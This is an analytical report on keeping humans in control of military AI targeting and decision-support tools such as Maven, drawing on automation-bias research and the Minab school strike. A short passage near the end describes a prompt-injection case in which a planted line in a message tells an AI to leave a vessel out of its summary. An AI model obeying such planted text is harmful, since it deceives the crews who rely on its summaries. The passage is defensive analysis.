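- **Authority to refuse.** The procedure should let the approver refuse without asking a superior. It also matters what happens next. If a refused target returns an hour later to a different officer, with no mention of the refusal, the authority is worth little.
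- **Actual refusals.** Suppose the tool is wrong 10% of the time and officers have reviewed 500 recommendations. About 50 should have been bad. If the officers refused two, they approved at least 48 bad ones or so.

A low number of refusals proves nothing by itself. If only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no wrong ones. Setting a quota for refusals would also be a mistake, because officers could meet it by refusing good recommendations. An exercise gives better evidence, because the organisers can plant wrong recommendations and count how many the approvers refuse.

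### Directive 3000.09 and the law

The official who spoke to NOTUS cited the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons without banning any type of weapon, and aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. As Lawfare explains, it sets out when a highly autonomous system needs an extra review before development.

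The directive requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. It doesn't require a "human in the loop" either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, points out that this phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. According to Just Security, "appropriate levels" has no formal definition, and the US told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is a fair reason, since a crew facing a missile can't deliberate for a day, but the vagueness leaves each headquarters to decide what the words mean on its own floor.

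The directive covers little of decision support. Suppose an AI-DSS ranks 200 buildings, an officer approves the first, and a guided missile hits it. The missile is at most semi-autonomous, because a person selected its target, and the directive requires its design to allow for human judgement. But the directive largely does not cover how the software came to rank that building first. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fit.

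Congress may close this gap. A House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the rules to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force, including systems for planning and target development. Clark called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight but worries that the restrictions will be slow to loosen as the tools improve.

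The Senate committee's version would require ways to intervene, shut a system down and return to manual control. It would also have the Pentagon's operational test office confirm that systems work in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Both texts are committee drafts, and the final law may differ.

The White House order of 5 June gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a rapid update could put US and allied personnel at risk, and asked what would protect them if the update shortened testing or limited human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the West Point experiment and was responsible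 for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less worried about a revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

The law of armed conflict applies regardless of what the directive covers. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The US has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and nearly all its NATO allies have ratified it.

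What counts as feasible depends on the time and information available, and a headquarters partly controls both. The headquarters might argue that three people could not verify 60 nominations an hour. An investigator could answer that it chose the number of checkers and could have slowed the tool down. The legal adviser should therefore review the staffing plan before the tool is used, because an adviser who sees only one nomination at a time can't tell whether anybody had time to verify it.

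## Training operators and whole crews

A procedure can require a watchstander to check an alert against the radar, but the watchstander has to know how, and the rest of the crew has to act on the result. Crews need to learn how to operate the software, where it fails, and how to use it together. The courses that armed forces have described publicly mostly teach people to operate the software.

### What the courses teach now

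The US Army began with its instructors. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, describes a week of lessons in February 2026 that prepared several Army organisations to teach Maven themselves. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said the Army was fielding Maven so fast that it had to deliver training as quickly as possible. At that point, the plan was an eight-hour course for operators. By June the course took six hours, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026), which lists the new curriculum:

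| Course | Length | Audience | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior leader overview | 2 hours | Senior leaders | Overview of Maven |
| Basic operator | 6 hours | Soldiers who use Maven | Maps and layers of data |
| Basic builder | 40 hours | Soldiers who make applications for their unit | Turning raw data into working applications |
| Advanced builder (in development) | 10 days | Selected soldiers | Automated data feeds and more complex applications |

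That month, instructors taught the operator and builder courses to 12 soldiers in Puerto Rico, just before their unit's training exercise. They also copied the Maven displays of the unit the soldiers would replace, which put the newcomers months ahead of schedule. A copied display keeps the previous unit's choices about what to leave out, so the new crew should ask what it omitted.

The first builder's course, in May, trained instructors from 11 Army training complexes, including some in Europe, Korea and Alaska. Stenson (2026), in *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills*, reports that participants brought problems from their own units, learned to import, transform and display data, and finished with a project. One participant wants to automate the writing of operations orders. The organisers intend every graduate to be able to build applications, including AI agents.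 A watch floor could therefore acquire untested home-made tools, so builders should probably also learn how to run a trial.

The course that comes closest to teaching the limits of AI is a 48-hour elective at the Army's staff college, described in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026). Students learn how language models work before building their own agents. Nearly two-thirds of the 130 students had little or no experience using AI in operations. The instructors compare AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart so that they know what to do when it malfunctions. This is a good reason to teach the mechanics, but soldiers may not notice a language model's wrong answer as readily as they notice a jammed rifle.

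NATO has mainly trained the people who run its exercises. More than 100 people attended a Maven course in August 2025, with one version for general users and another for developers, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). In January 2026 the centre showed its exercise teams new Maven tools for preparing exercises. That month NATO made the centre responsible for bringing AI into NATO training, according to the centre's *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (2026). The centre is therefore well placed to add faulty AI outputs to exercises for NATO headquarters.

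The US Navy's main publicly known AI training is the Naval Postgraduate School's one-year master's degree in artificial intelligence, whose first students were due to start in July 2026. Schehl (2025), in *NPS Launches New Master’s in Artificial Intelligence Focused on Warfighter Needs*, reports that it covers subjects including trustworthy AI and attacks on machine learning, and is for people who already know computer science well. Its graduates could design good training for a maritime operations centre. The school also developed a short course for defence leaders in 2022. The Marine Corps keeps its Maven training materials on a secure website, and Terrill reports that its implementation plan is still to come.

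None of these public descriptions mentions practice at finding wrong outputs, a pass mark for operators, or a whole watch crew training with a tool that fails. Restricted courses may include all of this. But AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) quotes an Army official as saying in August that the service was "rapidly trying to build classes" before soldiers receive new command systems, which should reach everyone in about 30 months. Courses written that quickly are likely to teach basic operation first.

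### Practising with a tool that fails

The most useful experiments come from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where students ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. In the first experiment, the aid gave some trainees false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that the trainees who had received false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system any more often when the aid was silent.

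Bahner and her two colleagues then tested how 23 students handled missed alarms. All of them were told that the aid could fail, but for one group it also missed two of the ten faults during training. The first time the aid missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to catch it in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. At the second miss the difference had almost disappeared (22% against 18%), presumably because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first. Exercises for watch crews should therefore include missed alarms, so that crews don't experience their first one on duty.

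Practice with missed alarms did not protect the students from wrong advice. At the end of the session the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the tool has. A crew that has practised only with ships the tool missed may still accept a wrong label on a ship it detected.

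Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the same simulation with 88 students in *Misuse of automation* (2010). Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When all 88 received a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 who had seen the early failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses until then. The students who had seen the early failure also checked slightly more of the relevant data before accepting a diagnosis (97% against 92%), without taking longer.

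Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the data they needed to recognise the error. Four of the five seem to have looked at the data without taking it in. The researchers learned this by asking students afterwards what they had seen. A watch-floor trainer should do the same, because a log can only show that somebody opened the radar display.

These were small laboratory studies of engineering students, and the comparison between 80% and 18% rests on about ten people in each group. Too many planted errors may also lead a crew to start rejecting good advice. In the Berlin study with 88 students, trust fell sharply after one early error and never fully caught up during a long run of correct diagnoses. An exercise therefore also has to count how often the crew rejects good advice.

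General lessons about AI may not be enough to stop people from following its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course, more than three times as long as the Army's operator course, that included evaluating AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others. About 70% of each group consulted the tool, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course didn't make the doctors immune to these errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped because it included no untrained doctors.

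The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts and teams as well as beginners. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some students who had practised with failures still missed the next one. Kahn and colleagues take their West Point results as initial evidence that training can reduce the bias, but they did not assign participants to trained and untrained groups. No published military experiment seems to have compared crews who practised with planted failures with crews who did not.

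### Losing the skill to work without the tool

A crew can check a tool, or take over when it fails, only if its members can still do the task themselves. The best-known recent evidence that people may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the video.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the drop.

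A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, but their results afterwards were not significantly different from before. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

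People who learn a task with AI from the start may be worse off than experts who adopt it later. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better on the exercises, but scored 17% lower than students who had never used it on an exam without AI. A new watchstander should probably learn to write a situation report by hand before seeing the tool draft one.

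People may also pick up a tool's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with advice from a biased AI and then classified more samples alone. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to repeat its bias when they worked alone. An instructor on a watch floor could check whether an analyst's unaided errors have started to resemble the tool's.

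These results probably matter most for imagery analysts, because searching a video for polyps is quite like searching satellite images for vehicles. Planning an ammunition delivery uses different skills. The doctors also kept performing colonoscopies, while a watchstander whose tool drafts every report may not write one for months. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated aid. This suggests crews need the most practice at the tasks the software does almost entirely by itself.

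None of this research sets an interval for practice. A reasonable starting point would be for each person to do their main task without the tool once a month, and for the crew to work through the fallback procedure for an hour every three months. Someone who falls below the standard could practise every two weeks until they meet it again. The monthly task should use recorded data, or someone else should watch the live tool, so that no real alert goes unread.

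These sessions can maintain a skill, but a single floor will struggle to measure whether that skill is declining. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in valid decisions from 80% to 70%, a project needs about 290 unaided tasks from before the change and 290 from after it. A floor with 20 people, each doing one task a month, would take more than 14 months to collect 290 tasks. Ten such floors sharing their results could collect them in about six weeks.

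### A programme with pass standards

CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of units that use AI decision support, but its recommendations don't include pass marks. The standards in this table are therefore proposals that a headquarters can adjust to its own task.

| Stage | What people do | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Individual basics | Do the task by hand, learn the software, then judge 20 saved outputs | Right decision on at least 18: accept, check first or reject |
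| Supervised shifts | Work six live shifts, two of them at night, beside a qualified watchstander | Supervisor agrees with at least 27 of 30 decisions, and the trainee can describe what each source showed |
| Crew exercise | Handle 120 outputs, 12 of them with planted errors, amid normal radio traffic | Stop at least 10 errors before anyone acts, including all that could kill the wrong people; reject no more than 5 good outputs |
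| Certification | Pass the exercise and work one hour without the tool | Meet the floor's normal deadlines for urgent tasks during that hour |
| Retraining after an update | Judge 20 outputs from the new version | At least 18 right before using it on a live watch |

The test of 20 outputs separates people fairly well. A candidate who judges 95% of outputs correctly has about a 92% chance of passing, compared with about 20% for one who judges 80% correctly. Several of the outputs must be wrong for the test to be useful, but the instructor should explain that errors are rarer in real use. Some of the correct outputs should look odd, so that candidates can't pass by rejecting anything unusual.

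Supervised shifts on a live watch can't reliably test whether a trainee catches the tool's errors, because there may not be any. If the tool is right 95% of the time, there is a 21% chance that 30 outputs contain no errors. Trainees can use these shifts to learn how to keep up with the queue, brief the next shift on the tool's faults, and interrupt a busy watch officer when an output looks wrong.

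**Crew exercises.** The planted errors should include failures of each function, as the Berlin experiments suggest. Three examples for a floor that monitors shipping are:

| Planted error | What the organisers do | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Freeze a patrol boat's position for nine hours while the map keeps refreshing | Notice the age of the report and call the boat before sending it anywhere |
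| Missing feed | Cut off one coastal receiver without announcing it | Mark the area as unmonitored and cover it by radar |
| Confident wrong label | Label a fishing boat "missile boat, 96%" | Identify it from another source and correct the shared display |

The organisers should stop the clock when the decision changes, not when somebody first notices the error. The Vincennes fired despite a correct warning. For each error, the organisers should record who noticed it, whom they told, and what that person did. If a junior watchstander spots the fishing boat but the watch officer never hears about it, the crew has failed that item and needs to practise reporting.

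The U.S. Army already has people who could do the grading. Its article *Army's JMRC creates world-class observer, coach/trainers* describes staff at a training area in Germany who monitor units during exercises, collect data and give feedback. They have to recertify for the job. To grade crews using the tool, they would need a list of the planted errors and access to the tool's logs. Someone also has to keep the exercise data separate from the live picture, or fictional contacts may remain on it after the exercise.

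A single exercise is a weak measure of a crew. If a crew stops 10 of 12 errors, its true rate could be from about 55% to 95%. Four exercises with the same result would narrow the range to between 70% and 91%. The standard for one exercise is therefore only a minimum, and the project should keep adding up the results over the year.

**Certification.** The Army plans to give graduates of its advanced builder course an additional skill identifier, a code on a soldier's record. That will help commanders find people who can build applications, but crews need a separate certificate showing that they can catch a tool's errors. It could last a year, or until the watch officer or more than a third of the crew changes. A crew that fails the test can keep standing watch but should do the tool's task without it until they pass.

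CSET also wants units to share their performance figures with data scientists and testers, which would show whether a failure is common to many crews. If eight crews out of ten miss the stale position, the display probably needs to show the date more clearly, and more training would be a poor substitute.

If an update only moves a button, a note at the handover is enough. A new model requires the test in the table, with fresh outputs, because people may have learned to look for errors that the old version made and the new one doesn't. If an update adds a function, the crew also needs an exercise in which that function fails. The Berlin students who had learned to distrust the aid's alarms did not become more careful with its diagnoses, and a crew may likewise apply little of its caution to a new function.

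### Training the commander

The Army gives senior leaders a two-hour overview, a third of the time operators get, although it will also add Maven to the curriculum at its School of Command Preparation. Commanders may never use the software themselves, but they decide how fast it runs, how many people check it and how much delay is acceptable. A course in spotting errors would not have changed what the Army expected of the Patriot crews in 2003.

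Commanders should take the operators' test of 20 outputs to learn how hard the errors are to see. They then need to practise setting the pace, for example in an exercise where 60 recommendations an hour reach checkers who can properly handle 30. A proposed standard is that the commander stops the queue growing within half an hour, by which time 15 recommendations will be waiting.

Next, a watchstander holds up a strike nomination because the image is old, and a higher headquarters calls to ask why the nomination is late. To pass, the commander should keep the hold until someone provides newer evidence, and should approve no strike that lacks a required check. The organisers can compare how long the crew's checks took before and after the call. If the average fell from six minutes to two because the commander told everyone to hurry, the commander should see those times before the next live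 watch.

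## Running the tool in operations and learning from errors

Passing certification shows that a crew could handle the tool on one day. Over the following months, data feeds change, the supplier updates the software, people leave, and an enemy may learn what the tool looks for. Larry Lewis, who advised the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". His reason, reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), is that a force that doesn't assess the results can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

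### What to measure, and who owns it

Each measure needs one owner who has to act on it. This is one way to assign them:

| Measure | Warning sign | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a random sample of outputs | A fall overall, or in one condition such as haze | An analyst who doesn't stand watch |
| Share of recommendations the crew overrides | A rate far below or far above the tool's error rate | Watch officer |
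| Age of the data behind the outputs | More items past the age limit than last week | The staff section that supplies the data |
| Queue length and time per check | A growing queue, or a short one with hurried checks | Battle NCO |
| Results before and after an update | Any type of case that got worse | Responsible AI officer, a post described below |

The sample has to be random, because people report only the errors they notice. Suppose the analyst compares ten outputs a day with what later turned out to be true, and 90% are right. A week of checks measures the accuracy to within about seven percentage points, and a month to within about three and a half.

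An average can still hide a serious weakness. According to 2024 figures in Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. The software has probably improved since then, but such a large gap is a reason to measure accuracy separately for each condition. If one output in ten comes from bad weather, a month's sample of 300 includes only 30 of them, and the accuracy estimate for bad weather could have a margin of error of 18 percentage points either way. The analyst should check more outputs from rare conditions, then correct for this when calculating the overall average.

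The override rate, which is the share of recommendations a crew rejects, doesn't show whether the crew is rejecting the right ones. A rate near zero may mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and a very high rate may mean that the tool has become worse or that the crew has stopped trusting it. A moderate rate is ambiguous too. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time. One crew rejects 80% of the bad recommendations and 5% of the good ones, while another rejects 10% of the bad and 13% of the good. Both crews override about one recommendation in eight, so the watch officer can't tell them apart by their override rates. The analyst has to sample both accepted and rejected recommendations to find out which crew is rejecting the right ones.

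The oldest records matter more than the average age of the data. If staff last verified 990 target records a month ago and ten others ten years ago, the average age is just over two months, which looks fine. The weekly figure should therefore be the number of records past the age limit.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about 430 a day over the month.

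Cameron Stanley described Maven's role at a Palantir conference in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He said Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into a common operating picture, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action that included the direction of attack and the munitions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also think AI tools helped make the campaign's pace possible, relying on press reports and statements by US Central Command, which ran the campaign. They quote its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds and that people will always make the final decisions.

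None of these accounts gives the number of targets Maven proposed, the time people spent on each, or how many were wrong. They also differ on what Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, does. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it scans and summarises documents. A headquarters has to know which of these its model does before it can decide what to sample. It needs to check summaries for omissions and proposed targets against separate evidence.

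A faster process can produce more errors even if each decision becomes more reliable. A headquarters that halves its error rate but strikes four times as many targets makes twice as many errors.

The number of targets struck also doesn't measure success. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A headquarters that reports targets per day should also report what the strikes achieved, or the crew will learn to aim for a high target count.

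### Developers on the floor at Transportation Command

US Transportation Command, which moves troops, cargo and patients around the world, used Maven for different work. When the war began, its leaders put data scientists and engineers on the floor of its global operations centre for the first time. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that these specialists would previously have sat in another building and received requests by email. Now operators brought them problems directly. The specialists had 24 hours to deliver a first version, then improved it using the operators' feedback.

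Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said they built roughly 33 applications in the first two weeks. The command's political adviser was receiving hundreds of pages of State Department cables, and one application picked out and summarised those likely to affect the command, such as cables about restrictions on bases or overflight. Another summarised the last 24 hours of movements, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds. Samuelson said this had previously taken four or five people hours.

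These are useful jobs for software, and the arrangement clearly shortened the path from a problem to a first version. But Samuelson helps run the programme, and Vincent's account gives no error rates. The count of late flights is easy to check by hand once a week. The cable reader is harder to test, because its worst error would be to leave out a cable that withdraws permission to fly over a country, and nobody will notice if the adviser reads only the summaries. Reading 50 randomly chosen rejected cables each week would give some idea of how often this error occurs.

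Twenty-four hours is also too short for the crew trial a project should run before relying on a tool. An application built that quickly should first be used for work where people still have the original documents and time to read them.

Some of the prototypes are still in use. A program written overnight for an emergency can easily become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The command could keep a register that lists each application's owner, the data and model it depends on, and its expiry date. The application would stop running on that date unless somebody had tested and renewed it.

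### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, records at least 157 deaths and identifies 123 of the dead as children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. The school had just announced it was closing because of the war, but parents had half an hour or less to collect their children.

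The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that was once part of the base. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. These details come from 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of US reporting. The Associated Press reported in March that Central Command had taken its coordinates from another agency's outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*.

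Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform.

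The third cause officials have described to the press is over-reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence, according to 凤凰网. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

The reviewers had a heavy workload. Planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, and Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for the command, denied in TribLIVE that only one person was assigned to the work, but gave no other number.

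People who know the targeting process disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, former officials told Albergotti that people were at fault. The base would have been on a list the US had compiled over decades, and reviewers would normally have confirmed the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have found the school. Officials also told The New York Times that month that new technology was probably not the cause.

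Later reporting gives AI a larger role. In September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that heavy reliance on AI was one of several failures, along with old intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said at a conference on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates AI's role, since the article's summary lists the AI system alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff.

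These accounts are compatible. People could have failed to correct the record years earlier, the software could have turned that record into a recommendation, and a person could have approved the strike. But nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. Cohen cites members of Congress as saying that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the defence secretary's advisers had told staff that the findings would not be released until at least 3 November, the date of the midterm elections.

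### Errors of data, software, checking and command

An organisation that blames "the AI" or "human error" for a strike like this may fix one fault and leave the others. Separating them shows that each needs a different remedy:

| Kind of error | What officials reportedly described | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The main database listed the school as part of a base, and the correction was in another system | Give every record a date of last verification and an owner who must correct it everywhere |
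| Software | Maven recommended the site and apparently did not flag the old record | Decide which program must flag old records, then test it with some |
| Checking | Reviewers did not discover the change, and some relied on Maven to do so | Have a person compare a recent image with the old one |
| Command | Senior commanders bypassed warnings to save time | Require a named person to give a reason for each bypass, and count them |

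The software error is the least certain. Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it, in which case some of the staff were relying on a check that nobody had built. It is also unclear how a missing check fits with the reported warnings. The warnings may have appeared in a program that those staff weren't using, or somebody may have dismissed them before the target reached Maven. Connecting the two programs would fix the first problem, but it would achieve little for the second unless warnings also became harder to dismiss.

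A watch floor should count bypassed warnings separately from overridden recommendations. If the log combines them, a crew that accepts nearly every recommendation and dismisses nearly every warning may have an override rate that looks normal, even though the crew has given up most of its control.

A high bypass rate may also mean that staff get more warnings than they can handle. Suppose 5,000 target records are past their verification date and each takes half an hour to check. Twenty analysts working eight hours a day would need about 16 days. No commander will wait that long once a war has started, so the headquarters has to check the records beforehand, beginning with targets near homes, schools and hospitals.

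### Reporting errors and near misses

CSET proposes that military units appoint a responsible AI officer, much as they already run safety and mishap programmes. The officer would document the system's flaws and users' mistakes, report incidents to a higher authority, pass on new information and improve the unit's general knowledge of AI. On a watch floor, this officer would also be a sensible choice to oversee updates.

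The proposal will work only if the officer can report bad news. Someone whose boss is responsible for the pace of operations will find it hard to report that the pace is causing errors, so the officer needs to be able to report directly to someone outside the unit. A small watch floor may have to give the role to someone who already has another job. That person should probably start with incident reports and updates, and leave the teaching to others.

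Near misses are worth reporting because they are more common than accidents and nobody has been hurt. If a logistics officer notices that the tool has counted one delivery of shells twice and only corrects the order, the next shift will face the same fault. A short report should record what the tool produced, what was true, how the officer noticed the error, and what would have happened if it had been missed. The responsible AI officer can then check whether other orders contain the same mistake.

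The random sample shows how many errors the reports miss. If a floor handles 2,000 outputs a month and the sample suggests that 5% are wrong, there were about 100 errors. If the crew reported 12, people either missed or didn't report the other 88 or so. The number of reports should rise when a floor starts asking for them, but it will soon fall if the commander treats that rise as a failure.

Other units also need to hear what went wrong. Cohen's sources said that Central Command "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the Minab strike, allowing only a handful of officers to see them, even though commanders still striking Iran could have used the information. By early July, analysts had also not begun the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which they review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to establish what happened. A US official told Cohen that the independent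 investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the investigation took so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers.

That may justify taking months to decide who was at fault, but it doesn't justify delaying a practical warning, such as "check when each target near a town was last verified". A headquarters can send that within days, without naming anyone or deciding who was to blame.

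### Reconstructing a recommendation

If the crew has kept the log that its watch procedures require, an investigator can rerun the same version of the tool on the same inputs, then change one thing at a time. Suppose the tool recommended striking a fuel depot that had become a clinic. If correcting the building's record removes the recommendation, the outdated record caused the error. If the tool still recommends the strike, something is wrong with the software or with the rules people gave it.

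The investigator next needs to establish what people saw on the display. If it showed only today's date beside a record from 2016, a careful reviewer could easily have missed the record's age. If it showed a warning that someone closed after two seconds, the investigator needs to know who closed it, how many other warnings were waiting, and what orders that person had about speed.

A language model may produce a different answer each time, so one rerun proves little. If a summary left out an important message, the investigator could regenerate the summary 50 times. If 20 of those runs omitted the message, this would be a regular fault that the trial should have found. If none did, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 6%, which is far too high for a crew to dismiss the omission as a one-off.

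The investigator also needs records that the tool never had. At Minab, the most important was apparently the analysts' 2019 note, which even a perfect copy of Maven's inputs would not have contained. The investigator therefore has to search other databases, find out who could have corrected the main one, and ask why they did not.

### Corrupted and compromised inputs

People can recognise old data by its date, but this check can miss a false report from an enemy, which may be only seconds old. For example, a ship's transponder can broadcast a false position.

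Software can reject some false reports because they are physically impossible. A cargo ship that appears to move 40 nautical miles in ten minutes would be travelling at 240 knots. The crew can also check a feed against the known positions of its own patrol boats, and should stop trusting the feed if it puts them in the wrong place. Neither method will catch an enemy who moves one false ship at a believable speed, so important tracks still need confirmation from radar or another independent source.

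People also corrupt data by accident. All Marine units, for example, have had to file their reports through a Maven application since 7 July 2026. Terrill (2026), in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*, explains that Marines now enter separate items of data instead of writing a narrative, and AI tools combine the entries into a dashboard for commanders. This should save a lot of copying. But a Marine who types 50 vehicles instead of five may send the error straight to the dashboard, with no surrounding text to make a reader suspicious. A form may also have no space for "we think, but haven't confirmed", and adding one would be a simple improvement.

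Language models may also treat text in a document as an instruction. An enemy who gained control of a partner's message account could send a routine-looking report with a line telling any AI system to leave a certain vessel out of its summary. Filters catch only some of these attempts, so a model that reads messages from outside should not be able to send orders or close alerts.

Switching off a corrupted feed protects only future outputs. If the corruption began at 01:00 and the crew noticed at 05:00, someone has to find every recommendation from those four hours that used the feed and warn everyone who received one. The search is quick if the software recorded each output's sources, and very slow otherwise.

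### When a supplier changes or withdraws a model

A tool can also change while its inputs stay good. Before a new version goes live, the responsible AI officer can run it beside the old one on 200 recent cases. If the two agree on 180, the judges need to examine only the other 20 to compare them. Suppose the new version is right in 13 of these, the old one in 5, and neither in 2. The new version is then four percentage points more accurate on the 200 cases. But if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten.

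The five cases that got worse deserve attention even if the average improved. If all of them involve ships moored side by side, the harbour watchstander needs to know before the next shift. The regular random sample also has to continue, because both versions could be wrong in some of the 180 cases where they agree.

A supplier may also stop providing a model, or the customer may stop wanting it. Albergotti mentions a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026, when Claude was already part of Maven. It is unclear from that account whether any crew lost a function, but a dispute at that level could remove a model that a watch crew uses every night.

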